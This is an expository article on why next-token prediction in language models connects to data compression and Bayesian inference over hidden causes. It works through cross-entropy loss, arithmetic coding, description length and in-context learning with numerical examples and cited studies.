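# What Next-Token Prediction Rewards in Language Models: Bayesian and Information-Theoretic Accounts

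## The training objective and the claim made about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Developers build one mainly through next-token prediction. They run the network over enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective doesn't refer to truth, grammar or the world the text is about. Networks trained this way can nevertheless translate, do arithmetic and recall who wrote which book, and researchers disagree about why.

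One influential answer is that a model cannot predict text very well without representing the process that produced it, such as a writer with opinions, a chess game, or a calculation. Two arguments support this idea, one from data compression and one from Bayesian inference, the rule for revising the probabilities of possible causes as evidence arrives. Both rest on the same few lines of mathematics about the training loss.

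### Tokens and whole texts

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. How closely tokens match words depends on the language. In English most tokens are roughly words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given "so long and thanks for", their illustrative model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

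A model that looks only one token ahead still fixes a probability for every complete text. The chain rule of probability does the work:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁ x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one next-token prediction. If the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, after "all", gives "the" a probability of 0.77, the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, also go the other way and recover next-token probabilities from whole-text probabilities. They add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix followed by the candidate token, then divide by the total for all texts that begin with the prefix. So the complaint that a model "only predicts the next token" does not identify any limit on which distributions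 over documents it can express.

Predicting one token at a time may still make the computation harder, because deriving next-token probabilities from the probabilities of whole texts means summing over exponentially many texts. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that states a large number and asks for its prime factors. A program can easily write such text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. The whole-text and token-by-token descriptions give the same probabilities, but those probabilities are far harder to compute token by token.

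### The loss and its lowest point

Training needs a score. For each token, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of one hundredth costs 6.64 bits, certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a token that the model had ruled out costs an infinite amount. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this score over every position of texts from the source. By the chain rule, the scores along one text add up to minus the log probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss and raising the probability of the actual documents are the same thing. (Those bits also have a literal meaning as storage space, which is where the compression argument begins.)

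Write p for the source's own next-token probabilities and q for the model's. The score splits in two:

−log q = −log p + log (p / q)

Now average both sides over text from the source. The first term on the right becomes the entropy, which depends on the source alone. The second becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, or excess loss:

cross-entropy loss = entropy + excess loss

The excess is never negative. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the average of log (q/p) is at most the log of the average of q/p. Averaging q/p under p adds up q over the tokens that the source can produce, which gives at most 1, so the log is at most zero. The excess is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest only at the source's own conditional distribution.

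If a source emits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, each token independent of the last, its entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.469 bits per token. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an expected loss equal to the entropy. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.3), or 0.637 bits, which is 0.168 bits above the entropy. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher loss, 0.677 bits, because B adds 6.64 bits each time it occurs. All three models rank A as the most likely token, and that prediction is right nine times in ten, but their losses differ because the loss depends on the whole distribution.

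The proof is about an average over the source, but developers have only a finite set of documents, and a model can push its loss on those documents below the source's entropy by memorising them. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) measures the effect of memorisation on an artificial Markov source, where each token depends only on recent ones and the entropy is therefore known. With the entropy at 5.019 nats per token, repeated training on the same data added 4.78 nats through memorisation, compared with 0.066 from the model's approximation error and 0.212 from estimation error. Randomly replacing some of the training tokens reduced the memorisation term to 2.02 nats. So "the optimum of the objective" has to mean the optimum on fresh text from the source. Even then, any prediction is equally good after a prefix that the source never produces.

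Nobody knows the entropy of real text, and a model's loss gives only an upper bound on it, as *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) points out. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a working estimate of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, so if the extrapolation is right, only about 7 percent of that loss is in excess of the entropy. That is a large assumption, because no one can compute the entropy of natural text independently to check it, as one can for the A-and-B source.

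### Processes with hidden states

The claim about prediction concerns the generative process, which is the mechanism that produced the data, and its hidden variables. Hidden variables are quantities that shape the data without appearing in it, such as the weather, a speaker's mood, or the position of a piece on a board that isn't shown in the text.

A hidden Markov model is the simplest useful case. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. Jurafsky and Martin use an example by the computer scientist Jason Eisner, in which a future climatologist has no weather records for one Baltimore summer but has a diary of how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. The hidden states are hot and cold. On a hot day the diary records 1, 2 or 3 ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and on a cold day with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first day is hot with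 probability 0.8. After that, a hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6, and a cold day follows a cold day with probability 0.5. If the first entry is a 3, the probability that the first day was hot rises from 0.8 to 0.94. The probability of a hot first day and a 3 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, the probability of a cold first day and a 3 is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.02) is about 0.94.

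With these numbers, keeping track of the weather barely improves a predictor's performance. Suppose one predictor learns each evening what that day's weather was, while another ignores the diary and always predicts the long-run frequencies (one third, 0.4 and about 0.27). The first predictor's advantage is only about 0.001 bits a day, because the weather barely persists overnight. If both kinds of weather lasted overnight with probability 0.95, the advantage would be about 0.09 bits a day. The hidden cause is equally real in both cases, but the reward for representing it depends on how much it changes the next token.

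Hidden Markov models can have many more than two states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, associate each token with a transition between states rather than with a state, and note that with arbitrarily many states, such models place no limit on how complex the data can be. Each hidden state depends only on the one before it, but the visible tokens generally lack this property, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that optimal prediction may need information from arbitrarily far back.

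### What Sutskever claimed, and what Shannon measured

The claim is about pre-training, the phase that optimises the next-token loss. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses "pre-training" only for this phase, and calls the later methods that adapt the predictor to useful tasks "mid-training" and "post-training". Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages: instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict tokens but computes the loss only on the response; preference alignment, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A deployed chatbot has also been through these later stages, so its behaviour is mixed evidence about what pre-training alone rewards.

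A model's weights change during training and stay fixed while people use it. In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that what the model gains this way exists only in the context and in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes from that context.

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He said that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that modeling statistics well requires understanding, since a system can compress them only by understanding what it is about the world that creates them. He included people's thoughts, feelings and ideas in that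 reality, and said "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". He therefore argued that a good enough predictor could estimate what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

A precursor of this idea is an experiment on people in Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, but no one had frequency tables for sequences longer than three letters. He used speakers instead, reasoning that they implicitly know a great deal about the language's statistics. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In a second version,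 the subject kept guessing each character until correct. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

Shannon used counts like these to derive bounds on the entropy of English. With about 100 characters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.76 bits for 27 equally likely symbols (the alphabet and the space). The lower bound strictly applies to an ideal guesser, and Shannon had only rough calculations to suggest that it still held for imperfect human guessers. Still, the range has held up well. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* uses a language model to get an estimate consistent with one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes performance at Shannon's game as essentially the objective on which developers now train these models.

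But Shannon reasoned from knowledge to prediction. His subjects knew English, so he could use their guesses to measure how predictable it is. Sutskever reasons from prediction to knowledge, which needs a separate argument. Shannon also credited speakers with knowing the language's statistics, which is less than knowing what a passage is about. One of his passages describes a reading lamp on a desk and a shabby red carpet. Some of the correct guesses probably drew on familiarity with rooms as well as with spelling, but we can't distinguish the two by counting correct letters.

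### Three things the claim could mean

Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark and call the intuition "natural, but not formal". Formalizing it produces at least three claims, which require quite different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the predictor with the lowest possible loss matches the source's distribution. This is a theorem, proved above, and it concerns only the distribution, not the mechanism that produces it. The source that emits A nine times in ten could be a loaded coin, or it could be a machine that moves between two hidden states and emits A nine times in ten from each. Both have the same best predictor, with the same loss, and no amount of text would reveal which one produced it.

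A stronger claim is that optimal prediction requires inference about hidden causes. In the ice-cream diary, the right probabilities for tomorrow depend on how likely it is that today was hot. The best prediction is an average of what each kind of weather would produce, weighted by its probability given the diary so far (the posterior predictive). Any optimal predictor must output the numbers this calculation would give, but it is less clear whether it must carry out the calculation. A table with an entry for every possible diary would give the same numbers without representing the weather. The stronger claim therefore depends largely on whether a predictor with limited memory and time could use anything like such a table. Shai and colleagues also point out that learning how the process works is different from working out which state it is in now from the tokens so far. A predictor that knows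 every probability in the ice-cream model still has to estimate each day's weather from the diary.

Sutskever's word "understand" fits best with the boldest claim, that trained networks actually contain the process, its states and its rules, somewhere in their weights and activations. This is a claim about particular networks, which gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to lower the loss) found using finite data and stopped short of the optimum. No theorem about the optimum can establish it. Researchers have to look inside the networks, or test them on cases where a predictor with the right rules and a predictor with a good imitation of them would give different answers. Nor does a low loss settle the matter, since the price of leaving something out can be very small. On the textbook's numbers, a network that ignored the weather and always stated the long-run frequencies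 would do only about 0.0002 bits a day worse than the best predictor that has just the diary to go on. (That is even less than the 0.001 bits for a predictor told the weather outright, because the diary gives only hints of it.)

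## Prediction as data compression

Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits while allowing the original to be recovered exactly. No scheme can shorten every file, because there are not enough shorter files to represent them all. A compressor therefore has to give short codes to likely files and longer codes to unlikely ones, which requires an estimate of what is likely. A next-token predictor supplies that estimate. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, turns any such predictor into a compressor whose output length for a whole text is within two bits of the predictor's total loss, measured in bits.

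### From a predictor to a code

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the probability the predictor gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that actually came next. It then divides that slice in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the following token, and repeats the process until the end of the text.

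Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the words "so long and thanks for", and the sender wants to transmit the rest, "all the fish". As before, the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" 0.77. (The other numbers below are only for illustration.) With the slices in alphabetical order, the encoding goes like this:

| Token | Probability | Total probability of tokens earlier in the alphabet | Slice kept | Width |
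|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0 | 0 to 0.44 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.066 to 0.405 | 0.339 |
| fish | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.151 to 0.354 | 0.203 |

The last slice has width 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.60, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole phrase. The sender picks out a range inside that slice by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, writing 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half. The bit 0 stands for the range 0 to 0.5, 01 for 0.25 to 0.5, 010 for 0.25 to 0.375, and 0100 for 0.25 to 0.3125. That last range lies entirely inside the slice, so the sender transmits 0100.

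The receiver runs the same predictor and sees that the range falls in the slice for "all". It then works out the slices for the next token and finds the range in the slice for "the", and does the same again to find "fish". Real systems also need a way to mark where the message ends, such as an end-of-text token. The four bits replace twelve characters, which would ordinarily take up 96 bits.

Each bit halves the range, so narrowing it to a slice of width w takes about log₂(1/w) bits, which here is 2.3. Rounding up to whole bits and fitting the range inside the slice add at most two more bits per text, however long the text is.

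Huffman coding, an older method, encodes each token in a whole number of bits. Applied one token at a time to the source that emits A nine times in ten, it needs at least one bit per token, more than twice the entropy of 0.469 bits. In arithmetic coding, an A shrinks the slice by only a tenth, which adds 0.15 bits. Arithmetic coding also works well when probabilities change with the context, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out, and a language model's probabilities change at every token.

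Averaged over text from the source, the code length is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on its tokens, plus at most two bits. The excess loss is the number of bits wasted by using the wrong probabilities. The model that assigned 0.7 and 0.3 to A and B had an excess loss of 0.168 bits per token, so on a million tokens its compressed file would be about 21 kilobytes longer than necessary. Reducing the loss is therefore the same task as shortening the code. Researchers can estimate the size of the compressed file from the loss without building the encoder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains.

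### A text model that compressed pictures and speech

The best-known demonstration is *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained on text. The test data were a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches from ImageNet photographs and LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, all split into 2,048-byte pieces. According to the abstract, Chinchilla compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, which was designed for images, and 30.3% for FLAC, which was designed for audio. The results table instead gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which leaves the ranking the same. Chinchilla compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.3%, compared with 32.3% for the general-purpose compressor gzip.

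Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt to pixels only through in-context learning, by picking up the statistics of each piece as it processed it. Compression did improve over the length of a piece. Not every text model can do this. A small network that the same group trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. Delétang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Chinchilla's training data included some images or audio encoded as text, but they could not rule it out.

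But the receiver cannot decode the text without the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla occupies 140 gigabytes, and the Wikipedia text it was used to compress was one gigabyte. With the weights included, the compressed text came to about 14,000% of its original size. The gzip program is a few kilobytes, so including it barely changed gzip's figure.

On a large enough dataset, Chinchilla would compress better than gzip even with its weights counted in the compressed size. If it kept compressing similar text to 8.3% of its original size, the space saved would equal the size of the weights after about 150 gigabytes, and the total would fall below gzip's after about 580. In experiments with small networks, for each amount of data, adding parameters reduced the total up to a certain model size. Beyond that size, extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

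### Counting the model

Adding the two sizes together gives a two-part code:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

The minimum description length principle recommends the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with its help. A complicated model has to save more bits on the data than it takes to describe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as a practical approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. However, the total depends on how the weights are encoded, and there are many ways to encode them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the choice of encoding in effect fixes the inductive bias, because it determines which models have short descriptions.

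Neural networks look like poor compressors by this measure. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers a case in which Alice wants to send Bob the labels of 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Bob already has the photographs, each of which belongs to one of ten classes. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the whole set takes 166 kilobits. Sending a good classifier with 32 bits per weight takes over 428 megabits, more than 2,500 times as much, not counting the labels. Published methods for compressing the weights still left more than 14 megabits.

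Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an untrained network, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first batch of labels in the plain code. Both then train the network on that batch, and because they follow the same procedure, they get identical weights. Alice uses this slightly trained network to encode the second batch, and Bob uses his copy to decode it. They both retrain on everything so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels to 45.3 kilobits this way, 27% of the plain code's length, with a network that classified 93.3% of new photographs correctly.

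The early batches take many bits to encode because the network has learned almost nothing yet. In one run, its predictions gave shorter codes than the plain code after about 1,000 photographs, but its total code length, including the early batches, did not match the plain code's until 5,000.

The prequential length is the sum of the network's losses on each batch, computed before the weights are updated on that batch. A developer who records these losses while training a language model in a single pass through the data gets the sum without extra computation, as the area under the training curve. Blier and Ollivier subtract the bits that the finished network would need for the same data, and interpret the difference as the information about the data that training has put into the weights. Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret, and prove that for networks that fit their training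 labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on one measure of the trained weights' description length. In their experiments on CIFAR images, the regret also correlated with the gap between performance on training data and performance on new data, with correlations above 0.9.

### When memorising pays

Whether a network gains anything by memorising depends on which of these bills we're looking at.

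If the compressed size excludes the weights, a network can always reduce it by memorising the training data, as happened on the artificial Markov source. A network that has stored every training document can encode those documents in almost no bits.

A two-part code removes that advantage. Large networks can fit random CIFAR labels perfectly, but their weights then have to hold 3.32 bits for every label, so the information has only moved from the part of the code that describes the labels to the part that describes the weights. Blier and Ollivier give a counting argument that, for more than 99.9% of random labellings, even the shortest possible code saves at most 11 bits out of the 166,000. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with an objective that includes the description length of the weights, the weights held about half of the total description length with the true labels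 and no information with false ones.

Prequential coding leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Alice must encode each label before the network trains on it, so memorizing a random label afterwards does not shorten that label's code.

Memorising does reduce the total number of bits under all of these schemes if the same material recurs. Suppose a famous passage takes 400 bits to encode from scratch, and 10 bits per appearance once it is stored in the weights. Storing it raises the total from 400 bits to 410 if the passage occurs once, but cuts the total from 40,000 bits to 1,400 if it occurs a hundred times. A good compressor of the internet should therefore memorise the Lord's Prayer and the standard software licences, and use more general regularities to predict most other text.

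The next-token loss contains only the second half of the two-part code, the length of the data given the model. It doesn't penalize the model's size or complexity, which weakens the argument that training on prediction rewards finding the shortest explanation of the data. Pointless memorising is discouraged instead by a steady supply of fresh text, and developers reduce this effect when they repeat their data. If training also favours simple models over complicated ones that predict equally well, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as the architecture or gradient descent.

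### From a code back to a predictor

We can also convert code lengths back into probabilities, by assigning a probability of 2⁻ᴸ to a text that a compressor encodes in L bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes this correspondence as especially direct when the learner must predict the next part of a sequence. It should therefore be possible to use any good compressor to generate text.

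Delétang and colleagues used gzip to generate text. To choose the next byte, they appended each candidate separately to the text so far, compressed the result, and assigned higher probability to candidates that lengthened the compressed file less. Given a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords, gzip produced a jumble of letters and punctuation with hardly any words. The language model Chinchilla continued the same passage in grammatical English about peerages and titles.

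One reason is that gzip is a much worse compressor of text. But the conversion itself also loses information. The gzip program saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier copy. A long repeat therefore takes few bits to encode, but testing candidates one byte at a time doesn't reveal that saving. Rounding also causes errors. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) illustrates this with a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so comparing the lengths for two candidates can give odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 1, but never the correct 3 to 2. The better of those two options wastes about 0.014 bits per token. This loss is tiny, but it recurs at every token, so the total grows with the length of the text.

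Mazor and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a better conversion exists for one class of compressors. A compression scheme is monotone if it preserves alphabetical order, meaning that whenever one text comes before another, its code comes first too. Arithmetic coding is monotone, because it lays out the slices in order. Their theorem runs in both directions:

- From a model whose expected loss on a complete text is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a monotone compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy.
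- From a monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a next-token predictor that is also within δ bits.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor, and feeding random coin flips to a decompressor turns a compressor into a predictor. Both constructions run efficiently if the original does. In the second, if a text has a code of L bits, the flips begin with that code with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the decompressor produces the text with at least that probability. The resulting distribution over whole texts has a loss on each text no greater than the length of its code.

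Getting next-token probabilities from a compression scheme is difficult because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts with a given beginning, and there are exponentially many. In a monotone scheme, though, all of those texts come from one unbroken run of bit strings. A binary search finds the two ends of the run, and its length gives the probability of the beginning. The probability that a token comes next is the probability of the beginning with that token added, divided by the probability of the beginning alone.

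The equivalence fails without monotonicity if one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Let each text consist of the generator's output followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the receiver can regenerate the output from it. That takes n bits, exactly the entropy. A predictor reading from left to right must predict the output before it sees the seed, and no efficient predictor can tell that output from random bits. Mazor and colleagues show that such a predictor's total loss must exceed the entropy by nearly n bits or more.

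The same obstacle arises in the prompt that gives a large number before its prime factors. So the claim that prediction is compression holds for one kind of compression, and a source can have a short description that next-token training can't reward an efficient model for finding.

### Do better compressors score better?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested how closely a language model's ability to compress text is related to its benchmark scores. They ran 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they gathered about 100 million characters or more of recent text (web pages, code from GitHub, or mathematics papers) that the models were unlikely to have trained on, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress it. Across all areas, the correlation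 between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, so models that compressed better tended to score higher. Scores were typically about 3 percentage points away from a straight-line fit. Within each area the correlation was around −0.95, even though the models came from different organisations and had different designs.

The result comes only from base models, meaning models that had been through pre-training but not the later stages, and only from short inputs. Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise, and excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the fit for mathematics because those models appeared to have seen some of the benchmark questions during training. Compression predicted scores much less well when the text did not match the skill, as when web pages were used to predict mathematics scores or code to predict general knowledge.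 This suggests that models have many separate abilities to compress particular kinds of text, each of which is correlated with performance on related tasks.

The relationship may not be linear either. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear relationship on the original three Python benchmarks. They then gave every model the same brief extra training on answer formats and tested a wider range of programming tasks and languages. This time they found a strong relationship (a correlation of −0.956) between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. It was weaker for single tasks and for the database language SQL. They suspect that the earlier results looked linear because they covered only one end of a curve.

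Neither study shows that better compression makes a model more capable. *Information Capacity* (2025) notes that larger models predict text more accurately, and larger models with more training also tend to do better at most other tasks, so scale alone could produce much of the correlation. Still, the studies do rule out the possibility that models lower their loss mainly by learning details of spelling and layout that are irrelevant to other tasks.

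### What a short code leaves open

A model that compresses new data must have captured some regularity in them, because data without regularities can't be compressed (Chinchilla's output on random bytes was slightly larger than the input). The code length doesn't show which regularity the model captured. In the speech experiment, for example, each piece of audio lasted around a tenth of a second, too short for most words, so Chinchilla's advantage over FLAC can't have much to do with what the speakers were saying. It must come mainly from regularities in the shape of the sound wave. Some of it may come only from flexibility, since FLAC's coding method assumes one fixed family of distributions and a language model can output any distribution.

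Counting the weights rules out the table with an entry for every possible text, because it would be far longer than any data it could help to compress. But many compact models remain, and any two that give the same probabilities produce the same code. In the ice-cream diary, one predictor could keep a running estimate of the probability that today is hot, while another could keep only the probability of three ice creams tomorrow. Either number can be calculated from the other, so the two predictors would compress the diary equally well, and code length doesn't determine whether the second one represents the weather.

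## Why the best predictor averages over hidden causes

The Bayesian argument can be more specific than the compression argument about what a good predictor captures, because it assumes that each document has a hidden cause, such as an author, a topic or a task, that stays the same throughout the text. Under this assumption, the predictor with the lowest loss averages the next-token probabilities under each cause, weighting them by how probable that cause is given the text so far.

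### The derivation

Let w(c) be the share of documents that come from cause c, and let p(x | c) be the probability that c produces the text x. The overall probability of x adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

p(x) = Σ w(c) · p(x | c)

The probability that token t comes next is the probability of x followed by t, divided by the probability of x alone. Writing both as sums over causes and regrouping gives

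p(t | x) = Σ [w(c) · p(x | c) / p(x)] · p(t | x, c)

The term in square brackets is the posterior probability of c, given by Bayes' rule, so the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. The left-hand side is the source's own next-token distribution, which is the only distribution that minimizes the loss. The training code doesn't need to include Bayes' rule, and the documents don't need to be labeled with their causes. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for training on many tasks. The tasks together form a Bayesian mixture, which is the unique best predictor on average.

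Suppose a source picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. One coin comes up heads with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The table tracks the best predictor over a run of heads. The last column compares it with a predictor that starts with the information that the source picked the 0.8 coin.

| Heads so far | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Probability of heads next | Extra bits if heads comes next |
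|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.017 |

The 0.68 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. It is the right prediction after one head because heads comes next in 68% of the sequences that begin with a head, even though neither coin has that probability of heads. If a predictor used only the likelier coin and predicted 0.8, its average loss on that flip would be about 0.06 bits higher. A tail cancels a head, so after one of each the two coins are equally likely again. In general, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails.

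### What it costs not to know the cause

The extra bits in the last column add up to 0.994 after four heads, and they never exceed 1, however long the run. This is an example of a general bound. The sum for p(x) includes the term w(c) · p(x | c), and no other term is negative, so p(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ p(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x | c) + log₂ (1 / w(c))

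On any sequence, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the true cause, where w is that cause's prior weight. Each coin has weight one half, so the limit is one bit for the entire sequence. If an author wrote one in a million of the training documents, the limit is about 20 bits per document, which is less than three characters of text ordinarily take to store.

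In compression terms, a sender could use log₂(1/w) bits to name a cause with prior weight w, then encode the data with the best code for that cause. Encoding with the mixture never takes more bits than this, apart from rounding, and the sender doesn't have to name a cause.

But the reward for inferring a cause grows with the length of the document. A predictor that ignored the earlier flips and always predicted 0.5 would lose 0.278 bits per flip compared with one that used the coin's true bias. Over a hundred flips, it would lose about 28 bits, while the averaging predictor would lose at most one. In the ice-cream diary, tracking the weather barely helped because the weather changed often. An author's style or a document's language persists for thousands of tokens, so the objective rewards a model far more for inferring it.

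Since the total extra loss is limited, the extra loss per token must eventually shrink towards zero. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the ratio between the mixture's probabilities and the true source's approaches 1, and derives how fast. The predictor may still never identify the cause. If two authors would continue the text in exactly the same way, the posterior may stay split between them forever without making the predictions worse.

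### Learning the average in advance

Although the posterior is easy to calculate for two coins, calculating it over every possible author is infeasible. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain how a network can approximate the result without doing that calculation. They studied memory-based meta-learning, in which developers train one network on many short tasks. At each step, the training program picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction loss on that sequence. After training, the network can adapt to a new task only through its memory of the current sequence. Pre-training on text fits this description if each document is treated as a task.

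During training, the network is never told which coin the program picked. In the training data, sequences that begin with a head continue with another head 68% of the time, and the loss pushes the network's prediction towards that frequency. Training therefore turns an inference problem into one of fitting averages. Ortega and colleagues describe the result as amortised inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, during pre-training, and reuses it on every later prompt. The prior also comes from the data, because w(c) is how often the cause occurs in training.

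In Ortega and colleagues' account, the adaptation happens in the network's memory, which tracks the summary of the past that matters for prediction. For coin flips, this summary is the number of heads and the number of tails, and for the two coins above, the difference between the two counts is enough. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions do not depend on earlier tokens cannot in general match the mixture, however large the model is.

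Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate two reasons why a network might predict badly from a prompt. The first is that the network may fall short of the Bayesian answer, which more training or a better architecture can fix. The second is that the prompt may leave several tasks possible, just as a single head leaves open which coin was flipped. Even the Bayesian answer is then uncertain, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce that uncertainty. Their analysis uses squared error rather than log loss.

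### Prompts as evidence about a shared concept

A prompt can contain examples of a task followed by a new case. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this example to show why the coin argument doesn't immediately explain in-context learning. Biographies typically move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, as the prompt does. Such a prompt is an improbable document, but Bayesian theorems about finding the right cause generally assume that the evidence comes from the distribution the reasoner expects.

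In Xie and colleagues' model, each training document starts from a randomly chosen concept, such as "Wikipedia biography". The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the tokens. A prompt is a series of examples, each k tokens long, that share one concept and are separated by a delimiter such as a line break. They assume that the language model matches the training distribution exactly, and ask what that distribution predicts after such a prompt.

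Every example provides evidence for the shared concept against its rivals, but the awkward joins between examples may provide evidence against it. The theorem requires the useful evidence to outweigh the worst that the joins could do. For every rival concept θ, the true concept θ* must satisfy

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the k tokens of one example. Each term is a KL divergence that measures how much the rival's prediction for that token differs, on average, from the distribution behind the prompt. The terms on the right are upper limits on the misleading evidence from an example's unusual starting point and from the delimiter. Suppose each example supplies 3 bits of evidence against a rival, and the starting point and delimiter together cancel at most 2. Then, on average, the odds against the rival at least double with each example and grow at least a thousandfold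 after ten.

If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the shared concept as the number of examples grows without limit. Its error rate therefore falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve. This guarantee applies only to the top-ranked answer and doesn't extend to the probabilities. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because the evidence grows with their length, k, while the penalty for the joins doesn't. That evidence includes the names and other inputs as well as their pairing with answers.

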